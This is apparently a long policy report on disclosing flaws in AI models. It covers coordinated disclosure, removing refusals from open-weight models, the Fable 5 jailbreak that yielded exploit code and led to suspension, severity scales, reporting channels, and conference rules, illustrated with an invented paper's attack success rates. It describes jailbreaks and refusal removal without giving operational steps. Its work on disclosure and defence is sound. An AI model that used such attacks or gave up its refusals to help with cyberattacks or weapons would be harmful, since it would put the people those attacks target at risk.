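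Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that developers should release a model openly only when they have credible evidence that they can manage its risks, and not because of ideology or commercial pressure. They point out that one company can now judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another publishes a similar one after minimal testing. Without common standards, outsiders can't check whether either company followed its own safety rules.

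## Whether anyone can fix a flaw in a model already downloaded

Someone who finds a serious flaw in ordinary software usually tells the maker privately and waits for a fix before publishing the details, a practice security researchers call coordinated disclosure. It depends on the maker being able to fix the flaw and on users being willing to install the fix. Neither is a safe assumption for an AI model that people have already downloaded.

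### How coordinated disclosure works

Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has helped people who find software flaws work with the companies that can fix them. Its *CERT Guide to CVD* describes coordinated disclosure as collecting information from the finders, sharing it with those who need it, and telling the public about the flaw and its remedy.

Suppose a researcher discovers that a home router accepts a hidden password. The process would go roughly like this:

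1. **Report.** The researcher sends the manufacturer enough detail to reproduce the problem. If the manufacturer doesn't reply, or several companies' routers have the same flaw, the researcher can ask CERT/CC to step in.
2. **Validation.** The manufacturer checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
3. **Embargo and fix.** Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet while the manufacturer writes and tests a patch.
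4. **Advisory.** The manufacturer, the researcher or CERT/CC publishes a notice that explains the flaw and tells people what to do about it.
5. **Deployment.** Router owners install the patch.

The embargo is usually the hardest part to get right. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* warns that announcing a problem without a remedy can give attackers an advantage until a remedy is available. But a leak becomes more likely as an embargo gets longer and more people know the secret, and somebody else may find the same flaw in the meantime. If attackers are already using the flaw, that is usually a strong reason to publish sooner.

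### Which steps survive when the weights are public

Open-source software also spreads in copies that nobody can recall, but its maintainers still practise coordinated disclosure. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* explains how to develop patches privately and keep a list of people to tell during an embargo. Most people who run the software want the patch, because the flaw exposes them to attack.

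Someone who removes a model's refusals, by contrast, is both running the software and attacking it. Even if the developer could offer an update to every copy, the people most likely to misuse the model would turn it down.

| Step | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Removal of refusals from a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The researcher tells the developer | The researcher can tell the developer and the sites that host copies |
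| Validation | The developer reproduces the jailbreak | Anyone with the weights can reproduce the edit |
| Embargo | Secrecy gives the developer time to protect every user | Secrecy delays the spread of a new method, but existing copies stay vulnerable |
| Fix | The developer adds a filter or retrains the model | The developer can change only the next release |
| Advisory | The developer can announce a remedy | The developer can warn people but has no remedy for existing copies |
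| Deployment | The developer updates its own computers | Each user decides whether to switch to a newer model |

The next release may not be any better, since the newer models in Young's 2026 study didn't always keep more of their refusals after an edit. People can also keep misusing the old model, although it will become less attractive as other models improve. Websites can remove only the copies they host.

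Disclosure works better when a company has built a chatbot on an open model and outsiders find a jailbreak for it. The company doesn't want its chatbot to give harmful answers, and it can install a newer model or put a filter in front of the old one. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* notes that a flaw in one model could recur in dozens of products built on the same technology. Telling the companies behind those products could lead to repairs, even though the weights are public. Their customers can send prompts but can't edit the model, so abliteration doesn't threaten these chatbots in the same way.

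### What Anthropic could do about Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over a jailbreak showed how much control a developer has over a hosted model. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence.

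According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June. These barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or a second model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

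*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. It says the order came after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests to the model. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and an older model answers the blocked requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

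The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Officials said it came from a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic initially described it as narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence. After reviewing the report, Anthropic said several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

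One of those models was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order stopped people from using a hosted model while a downloadable one could give them the same help. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor, so an outside comparison would be more convincing. Anthropic says that CAISI examined its old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong, but that general assessment doesn't establish how much this jailbreak helped an attacker.

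If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, an order could have stopped Anthropic from distributing more copies, but people who already had a copy could have kept using it. The new classifier wouldn't have helped much either, because it is a separate system that anyone running the model on their own computer could leave out.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

The dispute was harder to settle because the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework. Its five levels run from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

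Assessors score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

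They add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and give the jailbreak a level of 0, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 if it got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. Every security scanner can now detect the flaw, so an attacker would gain nothing from the same jailbreak, and it would get a level of 0.

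Anthropic designed the draft for prompts that bypass safeguards against cyberattacks, not for edits to a model's weights. Three of its criteria would still be easy to apply to abliteration, but they wouldn't distinguish well between abliterated models. A typical edit weakens refusals on many subjects, so its breadth would be high. The finished model is easy to weaponize because it needs no special prompting, and the method is easy to discover because it has been public since 2024. Most of the difference between two edited models would come from capability gain, which depends heavily on what the original model could do.

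Capability gain is the most useful of the four for open models, but it has the same weakness as authors' claims about marginal risk. The first edited copy of an unusually capable model might score highly, but a second with the same abilities would score zero because the first would already be widely available. Assessors could avoid this by suppressing the original model's refusals and scoring it before release, much as OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

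A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0 for discoverability, while one that is already public gets the maximum. An author who posts an unknown technique online can therefore raise its severity without changing how it works.

CNAS proposes similar criteria, including "diffusion", which measures how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak. At the top of this scale, CNAS distinguishes between openly publishing a technique and openly publishing a ready-made prompt. The equivalent distinction for abliteration is between describing the method and posting an edited model.

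Anthropic's draft also lets assessors raise the level when nobody can fix a problem soon. This would apply to every downloaded copy of an open model, including weak models that can't do much harm. Raising the level for all of them would make the scale less useful for deciding what to worry about. Assessors could instead raise it only when the edited model offers a substantial capability gain, since a permanent flaw matters much more when the model can do something dangerous.

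A severity level is also supposed to guide the response. For the most serious jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The developer of an open model can't make that promise about copies it doesn't control. In response to a high level, the developer could still delay its next release, or a website could stop hosting the model.

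In November 2026, Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on the one for software flaws. Its criteria include capability gain, scope and ease of use. A common scale would be better than each company having its own, but the companies writing it have an interest in how their models score.

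### Where a researcher can send a report

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products and found no formal reporting channel at 96 of them (36%). Only 48 (18%) specifically mentioned AI flaws.

Jailbreaks were in scope 27% of the time, while model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) was in scope 90% of the time. So companies were much more willing to hear that someone could steal their model than that someone could misuse it. Reports of extraction are mostly pointless for an open-weight model because the developer gives the model away, but reports of misuse still matter.

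Piao and colleagues also suggest that companies' policies may have covered AI flaws only after academics had studied them and real incidents had occurred. Some policies have changed since that study. After the Fable 5 dispute, for example, Anthropic opened a programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers still have no good way to report most jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper has found several serious ones, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. Their organizations could benefit from more outside testing, but both writers also know the problem firsthand. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company now known as SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

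Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google has said that these problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on the feedback buttons in its products instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those buttons, they found no way to explain how a jailbreak worked or to track their report.

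They also object to the non-disclosure agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their programmes on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's agreement prevents researchers from discussing jailbreaks without its permission, even ones it has fixed. In ordinary software security, an embargo used to last a few months, and the finder could privately warn other companies with the same flaw. These agreements leave it unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell more than one of them.

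Anthropic's newer programme for Fable 5 shows that a company can be less restrictive. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing a date with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open because the suspension put it under pressure, not because cyberattacks are a greater danger than biological weapons.

Their third complaint is that companies grade the severity of jailbreaks in their own models, often by rules they don't publish. A company that accepts a report as serious has to admit that its safeguards failed. It may also worry that a written record of the danger could help someone sue it later. These incentives are real, but they don't show why a company ignored any particular report. It could also have failed to respond because its inbox was badly organised.

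Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes immediately:

- Non-disclosure agreements should let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and warn governments and other affected companies at any time.
- Developers should publish their grading rules, ideally with a right of appeal to an independent expert.
- Reporting programmes should run all year and cover a wide range of harms.
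- Companies should regularly share information about jailbreaks and ways to stop them.

One longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would take in reports, grade them by common rules, notify all the affected developers at once, and set a limited embargo. It would also pay researchers and publish how long each company takes to fix its models.

Most of these proposals assume that the company can repair the model once it knows about the problem. Non-disclosure agreements are less of an obstacle to studying an open model, because researchers can download it without joining a programme and can usually publish whenever they like, though the licence may add some restrictions. The lack of reporting channels is a bigger problem for open models, because a researcher who wants to warn the developer may not know whom to contact.

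A clearinghouse would need to measure progress differently for open models, because the developer cannot fix every copy already downloaded. It could record whether the developer's next release had the same weakness. That would give developers a reason to act on a report and let customers see which ones did.

CNAS wants two US government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, to receive reports, reproduce the attacks, test them on other models, judge their severity and authorise public disclosure. Government experts may be better placed to judge whether an answer about weapons is dangerous. But a researcher outside the United States might not want an American intelligence agency to decide what they can publish, and most reports aren't about weapons. An independent clearinghouse that passed the most dangerous cases to government experts would probably attract more reports.

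### One report for many recipients

Researchers have already built part of such a system. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations. Only three of the systems let people report anonymously. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and someone who found a flaw in several companies' models often had to fill in several forms.

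FLARE-AI replaces these with one form. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. Other reporters must fill in six fields and can add up to about 30. They can then download the report or send it to developers, government agencies and databases of AI incidents.

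CERT/CC is one possible recipient. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC's experts will review reports and, where necessary, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue a CVE ID, a reference number that security teams use to track a flaw. AI researchers can get help from people who have coordinated software disclosures for decades.

The system launched on 1 July 2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) called it a demo and said that it delivered reports to only a few organizations. Nobody had yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster repairs.

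FLARE-AI can send reports to sites that host models, which could be especially useful for open-weight models. When a researcher finds a flaw in one, many people may already have published modified versions with the same weakness. The host can often see which models were derived from the original, while the developer may not know that many of them exist. One of FLARE-AI's lead authors works at Hugging Face, the largest host.

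Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work. They also found that only two of the forms they surveyed, CERT/CC's and Google's, included a question about whether a flaw was already public or soon would be. This is one of the first things the recipient of a report on refusal removal needs to know. A new method might justify urgent work before the next release, but the developer may learn nothing new from a report that abliteration works on yet another model.

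### Is it worth warning anyone about an open model?

Nobody can repair the copies of a model that people already have, so a researcher might reasonably question why they should delay a paper. A delay can keep a new method from attackers for a few months, but every existing copy will be just as vulnerable when the paper appears. Attackers who already have another working method lose almost nothing in the meantime.

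An early warning can still help developers who haven't released their next model. Suppose that on 1 March a researcher discovers a new way to remove refusals, and a developer plans to publish a model's weights on 20 March. If the researcher warns the developer that day, the developer has 19 days to test the model and decide whether to postpone the release. A warning on 21 March is too late for that model. If the model were hosted instead, the developer could still add a filter after the launch.

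The model's release date therefore matters more than the paper's publication date. Some developers leave time for checks before a release, as Z.ai planned to do with GLM-5.3.

The developer could also learn about the method from the paper, so the researcher may not need to delay publication to help. But a developer can miss one paper among thousands, so a private message is more reliable. It can also include code or other details too risky to publish.

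A private warning and a short delay should be enough for a small improvement on a well-known method. A longer delay makes more sense if the method defeats a new safeguard that had withstood every earlier attack, particularly when other developers are about to rely on it. They could then change their plans before the method becomes public, although models already released with that safeguard would stay vulnerable.

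Evaluators can also use an early warning to add the method to the tests they run on models before release. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports include how often a flaw produces bad outputs on relevant prompts, because this helps recipients decide what to deal with first and recognise flaws that may affect other models. An attack success rate is a measure of this kind, so it could be quite useful in a private report, especially if the researcher explains how many attempts they made and how they judged the answers. They can share the figure this way without publishing it.

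Defenders can sometimes fix the systems an attacker would target, rather than the model itself. CNAS suggests that if a jailbreak makes help with cyberattacks widely available, the government could strengthen the systems most likely to be attacked. Similarly, if an edited open model finds a flaw in a popular web browser, a researcher can report it to the browser's developer. Ordinary coordinated disclosure works well here, because the developer can write a patch and most users will want it. It doesn't help with dangers that no one can patch, such as explosives.

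Researchers should also be selective about whom they tell. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the method, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is:

1 − 0.98^*n*

If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking the method, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five recipients and 64% with fifty. The 2% is only a guess, but an open model may have hundreds of hosts, resellers and modified versions, and most of the people behind them couldn't use the details. It would be better to give the full method to developers preparing a release and to the evaluators who test their models, and to tell the others only what they need to know to act.

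## What existing guidance asks of authors

Someone who finds a better way to remove refusals has to decide whom to warn, what to publish and when. Researchers and conference organisers have written advice and rules that bear on these decisions. Most of this guidance covers code, models and harm in general, and very little of it mentions attack success rates.

### How often authors discuss harm or warn anyone

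Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 for their April 2025 survey of ethics in language-technology security. They found no discussion of ethics in 41 of them, even though they counted as little as a few lines in the conclusion.

Only 37% of the 80 papers raised the possibility of misuse. Some researchers who proposed defences thought nobody could misuse them, while another team warned that criminals might study its defence to evade it. None of the papers reported coordinated disclosure, and 36% had no usable public code, sometimes because the link was broken or led to an empty page.

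None of the 80 papers reported disclosure, but some authors may have emailed a developer without saying so. Many attacked small models they had trained themselves, so they had nobody to warn, but others attacked models from companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI. If the 80 papers were a random sample, the share of all such papers that reported disclosure would probably be below 4%.

The survey is less informative about refusal removal. Lent and colleagues searched for "security" together with older terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion". These mostly turn up papers about fooling a model with altered wording, planting a hidden trigger in it, or recovering private data from it, none of which is abliteration. The survey also left out papers that hadn't been peer reviewed, and Lent and colleagues fear that standards are worse in those.

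The four papers on refusal removal by Arditi and colleagues, Piras and colleagues, and Young all include an ethics statement. Weak arguments in ethics statements may therefore be a more common problem in this field than missing statements.

### Advice for authors

Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publishing, and that the paper say they did. For open-weight models, they recommend a "best-effort" attempt to alert the developer or the site that hosts the model. They admit that how best to disclose such risks, "if at all", is an open question.

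They suggest using a company's channel for bug reports if it has one. For a smaller developer, they suggest emailing the people who wrote the paper about the model, or opening an issue on GitHub or Hugging Face. An issue on a public project is normally visible to everyone, so describing a new method there makes it public. A researcher can avoid this by sending an email or opening an issue that only asks for a private contact.

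Warning developers also takes time. Researchers are under pressure to test their methods on more and more models, and although a program can run the extra tests, a person has to write to each developer and answer questions. A study like Young's, which began with ten original models, could require several such conversations. An author who tests 50 models may reasonably warn only the developers who would learn something new.

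Lent and colleagues ask authors to explain any decision to withhold code. They also want researchers to consider harm while they are still designing a study, including the harm that not doing it might cause. By the time a paper is finished, its authors may already have posted an edited model or chosen test requests they can't safely share, and they can then do little in an ethics statement except defend those choices.

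### What four publication venues require

Authors can easily ignore advice, but conference organisers can reject papers that break their rules. NeurIPS and ICLR are two of the largest machine learning conferences, ACL Rolling Review is a shared reviewing service for language technology conferences, and USENIX runs a major computer security symposium. Their current rules differ quite a lot.

| Venue | Discussion of ethics | Warning developers | Code and models |
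|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Compulsory checklist with questions about harm and safeguards | Authors should follow the system owner's procedure | Code encouraged; high-risk models need safeguards |
| ICLR 2027 | Statement recommended if the work raises concerns | General duty to tell the appropriate parties about problems | Code encouraged |
| ACL Rolling Review | Compulsory checklist with a question about risks | No question in the checklist | Questions about settings, licences and intended use |
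| USENIX Security 2027 | Appendix strongly encouraged | Guidelines from 2026 expect a warning before submission | Compulsory appendix that lists what authors share or explains why they can't |

NeurIPS rejects papers submitted without the checklist, but authors can answer "no" to a question if they justify it in a sentence or two. Reviewers who suspect a breach of the code of ethics can refer a paper to an ethics committee. According to the conference handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), that committee can only comment, though the program chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. These rules make authors consider the risks without requiring any particular decision.

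One rule in the handbook prohibits circulating research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity", which, read literally, could cover almost any paper on removing refusals. But in the same handbook, the organisers tell authors who expose a security vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures, so they evidently expect to publish some research on attacks.

How well that disclosure rule works depends on the owner's procedure. Many AI companies have no procedure that covers jailbreaks, so an author could comply without warning anyone.

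ICLR's code of ethics, last reviewed in August 2020, has a broader requirement that researchers tell the appropriate parties, including "any party that may deploy the system", about a system's potential problems. Anyone can deploy an open-weight model, so the requirement could even support telling everybody. The code doesn't cover how to warn a developer privately or how long to wait before publishing.

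The security researchers at USENIX have more experience with disclosure, and their rules are more specific. In the guidelines for its 2026 symposium, USENIX expected authors to report a vulnerability as soon as they discovered it, unless they had strong reasons to wait. Reviewers could reject a paper if its authors hadn't reported the vulnerability before submitting. Authors also had to say whom they had told and what happened next.

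The 2026 guidelines also warn authors not to assume that an ethical argument from similar past work applies to their own, because circumstances and knowledge change. This challenges a common defence of work on refusal removal. An author who wrote in 2024 that current models posed little risk can't simply repeat that in a paper about a much more capable model. The guidelines add that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it.

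USENIX made the ethics appendix optional for 2027. According to the preliminary call for papers, the organisers expect most established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis, and want to save the effort for work with new or substantial risks. This should produce fewer empty statements. But authors now judge first whether their own work is risky, and those who most need a careful analysis may think they don't need one. Reviewers can still ask for more information or reject the paper.

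### When submitting means publishing

The conferences also differ in how they handle papers before acceptance. Authors can easily overlook this difference, which can defeat a plan to withhold information.

Every paper still in the ICLR process after the submission deadline becomes public and stays online, even if reviewers reject it or its authors withdraw it. Code that authors upload with a paper also becomes public. To keep code private, they have to wait for the discussion period and post a link that only the reviewers and area chairs can see.

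For the 2027 conference, the deadline was 16 September 2026 and public discussion began on 29 October. An author who wanted to give a developer 90 days' notice before that discussion had to write by 31 July, nearly seven weeks before the submission deadline. For 60 days' notice, the author had to write by 30 August. An author who waited for the paper to be accepted in December would have written more than a month after the discussion began.

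At NeurIPS, by contrast, rejected papers stay private unless their authors choose to release them. USENIX treats submissions as confidential and asks authors to share their code and models with reviewers even if they don't plan to make them public. This is sensible for attack research because reviewers can check the work without every reader getting a copy. However, reviewers are busy volunteers and may not rerun experiments, which limits the check.

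All three conferences let authors post a paper online before peer review. Many do, so the date of that early version is often the one that matters to a developer. The rules also don't apply to hobbyists and toolmakers who never submit papers.

### An invented paper

The differences between these rules are easier to judge in a particular case. Suppose a team improves on an existing method of removing refusals and tests both methods on five open-weight models, with 400 harmful requests for each. Edited versions of the first four models are already public. The developer of Model E trained it to keep refusing after an edit, and until now this has mostly worked. The attack success rates are as follows:

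| Model | Existing method | New method | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| B | 88% | 90% | 2 points |
| C | 85% | 88% | 3 points |
| D | 82% | 84% | 2 points |
| E | 25% | 81% | 56 points |
| Average | 74% | 87% | 13 points |

The team now has to decide what to do with the finding, the scores, their margins of error, the code, the configurations and the edited models.

#### The finding

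The team has found that Model E's safeguard fails against a slightly different edit. None of the guidance forbids publishing this finding. ICLR comes closest to addressing it directly, by listing "potentially harmful insights" among the topics an ethics statement might cover.

The guidance conflicts over how much to explain. NeurIPS tells authors whose main contribution is a new algorithm to make clear how to reproduce it. In their report on the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues recommend considering whether information merely documents a weakness or makes it substantially easier to exploit. The statement "Model E's safeguard can fail" documents a weakness, while step-by-step instructions would make it easier to exploit. A useful scientific explanation of why the safeguard failed would probably be somewhere in between.

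The team should warn Model E's developer first, in case it is about to use the same safeguard in another model. After a reasonable delay, there is a strong case for publishing the finding, because other developers might otherwise copy a safeguard that doesn't work.

#### The average score

No guidance treats publishing an average as a problem, and MLCommons published averages while withholding more detailed results. This average would be of little use to someone who wants to misuse a model, because it doesn't identify which model's safeguard has failed.

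The average would also mislead everyone else. Model E accounts for 56 of the 65 points that the five models gained in total, but the rise in the average from 74% to 87% looks like a general improvement. In this case the average is safe to publish mainly because it leaves out Model E's gain, which is the most important result.

#### The score for each model

A paper that gave only the average would fit badly with the NeurIPS requirement that claims match the experimental results and reflect how widely those results apply. Readers need each model's score to see that the new method is hardly better on most models. A company choosing a model also needs to know that Model E has lost its main advantage.

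The same score could attract people who want an edited version of Model E, but the conference rules would let the team publish it without deliberately deciding to. USENIX requires authors to account for their "artifacts", which it describes as items such as source code, datasets, models and scripts. The NeurIPS question about safeguards covers data and models, and Lent and colleagues' advice on release covers code. A score doesn't fall into any of these categories. Authors' general duty to consider harm could include harm from a score, but nothing prompts them to think about it.

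MLCommons is the exception, because Maple and colleagues applied the same worst-case test to results as to prompts and code. MLCommons is also trying to influence international rules. It took part in a joint contribution on responsible disclosure to ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard being developed by an international AI committee, and plans to contribute more. The standard seems unfinished, so authors can't yet rely on it to settle the matter.

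The team probably does need to decide whether to publish Model E's score, but the decision should be quick and depend on what else they release. If they post the code, anyone can run it and measure the score, so hiding the number would protect nobody. If they withhold the code and the details of the method, readers would learn from the 81% only that somebody has succeeded. That might encourage a toolmaker to try, but the published finding would have much the same effect.

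The score is most sensitive while the developer is considering the private warning. The team should include the score in that warning, in line with Stanford CRFM's advice on flaw reports, and publish it alongside the finding. For the other four models, the team has little to decide, because the scores have barely changed and edited versions are already available.

The developer shouldn't be able to veto publication, because it has an interest in hiding a bad score. MLCommons notified developers of its results, but they could decline publication only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking. None of the eight models had such a restriction.

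#### Margins of error

The guidance is most consistent on margins of error. NeurIPS asks authors to report them and explain what kind of variation the margins measure. ACL Rolling Review asks authors to state whether a figure is the best of several runs, an average, or the result of a single run.

Model D's new score of 84% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, so a rise of two points could easily be due to chance. The team used the same requests for both methods, which may make the comparison somewhat more precise. But repeating the edit could change the score by more than two points, as Young's experiments with small models showed. Model E's rise is much too large to explain this way.

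Margins of error should also account for the judge's mistakes. Maple and colleagues withheld detailed results partly because their margins would have covered only the choice of requests, not the judge's errors. For the invented paper, people could label a sample of responses from the original and edited versions of Model E to check the judge.

Margins of error give an attacker no practical help, so the only real objection to reporting them is the computation that extra runs require. NeurIPS accepts this as a reason to omit them. That may be reasonable for an experiment that takes a lot of computation, but abliteration takes little enough that a team could usually repeat it a few times.

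#### The code

USENIX puts the most pressure on authors to share code, but it has the clearest exception. In 2026, USENIX let authors withhold material to stop people from using an attack "before defenses are deployed". Some copies of Model E will never receive a defence, so this reason could justify withholding the code forever. The 2027 call lists "adversarial risk" without mentioning a time limit.

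In its 2026 call for artifacts, USENIX said that authors who couldn't share one part of their material should still share the rest. The team could publish the code that scores responses and calculates margins of error, and withhold the code that edits the models. Readers could then check the calculations, and toolmakers would gain little because they already have plenty of ways to count refusals.

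If the team submits to ICLR, it has to make this choice before uploading anything. At USENIX, it could show reviewers the editing code in confidence. Wherever it publishes, it should tell readers what it withheld and why, as Lent and colleagues advise.

#### The configurations

A configuration is the set of choices the team made when running the method. ACL Rolling Review asks authors to report the best values they found, because these are "critically important for others to build on". MLCommons withheld its detailed configurations because they would help people build attacks. Both reasons are sound, since knowing which choices worked best on Model E would save researchers and criminals the same amount of trial and error.

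The checklist was designed for language research in general, where helping others repeat a result is nearly always good, but it allows authors to answer "no" with a justification. The team could report how it searched, how many configurations it tried, which requests it used to choose between them and how much the results varied. It could then share the best configuration for Model E only with reviewers and people who build defences.

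This would give readers most of what they need. If 300 configurations failed and one reached 81%, the safeguard is stronger than the score suggests, at least against people who would give up after a few attempts. If nearly all of them worked, the safeguard is very weak. Readers can tell these cases apart without knowing which configuration was best.

#### The modified models

The guidance is most cautious about releasing models. NeurIPS asks that models with a high risk of misuse be released with safeguards, such as safety filters or a code of conduct that users must accept. ACL Rolling Review suggests restricting who can download a model. Both venues ask authors about licences, which may forbid sharing an edited version of a model.

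Some of these safeguards make little sense for a model edited to stop refusing. A user can run the model without the filter, and someone planning a crime will readily agree to a code of conduct. Restricting access could help if a person checks each request.

The NeurIPS checklist also accepts a better option, access to a hosted model, as one way to let others verify a result. The team could run the edited Model E on its own computers and let approved researchers send it prompts. These researchers could check the refusal rate and judge the answers for themselves, but they couldn't copy the model. Researchers who wanted to study its internal activity would need more access, which the team could consider separately.

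Edited versions of Models A to D would add little to what people can already download. An edited Model E would be the first of its kind, so the team should keep it off public sites even if it publishes everything else about the finding.

How much this matters depends on what Model E can do, and the conference rules give almost no help in judging that. NeurIPS doesn't define "high risk for misuse" beyond broad examples such as language models and image generators. A team that edited a small, outdated chatbot and a team that edited one of the most capable open models would answer the same question, and each could decide that its model wasn't high-risk.
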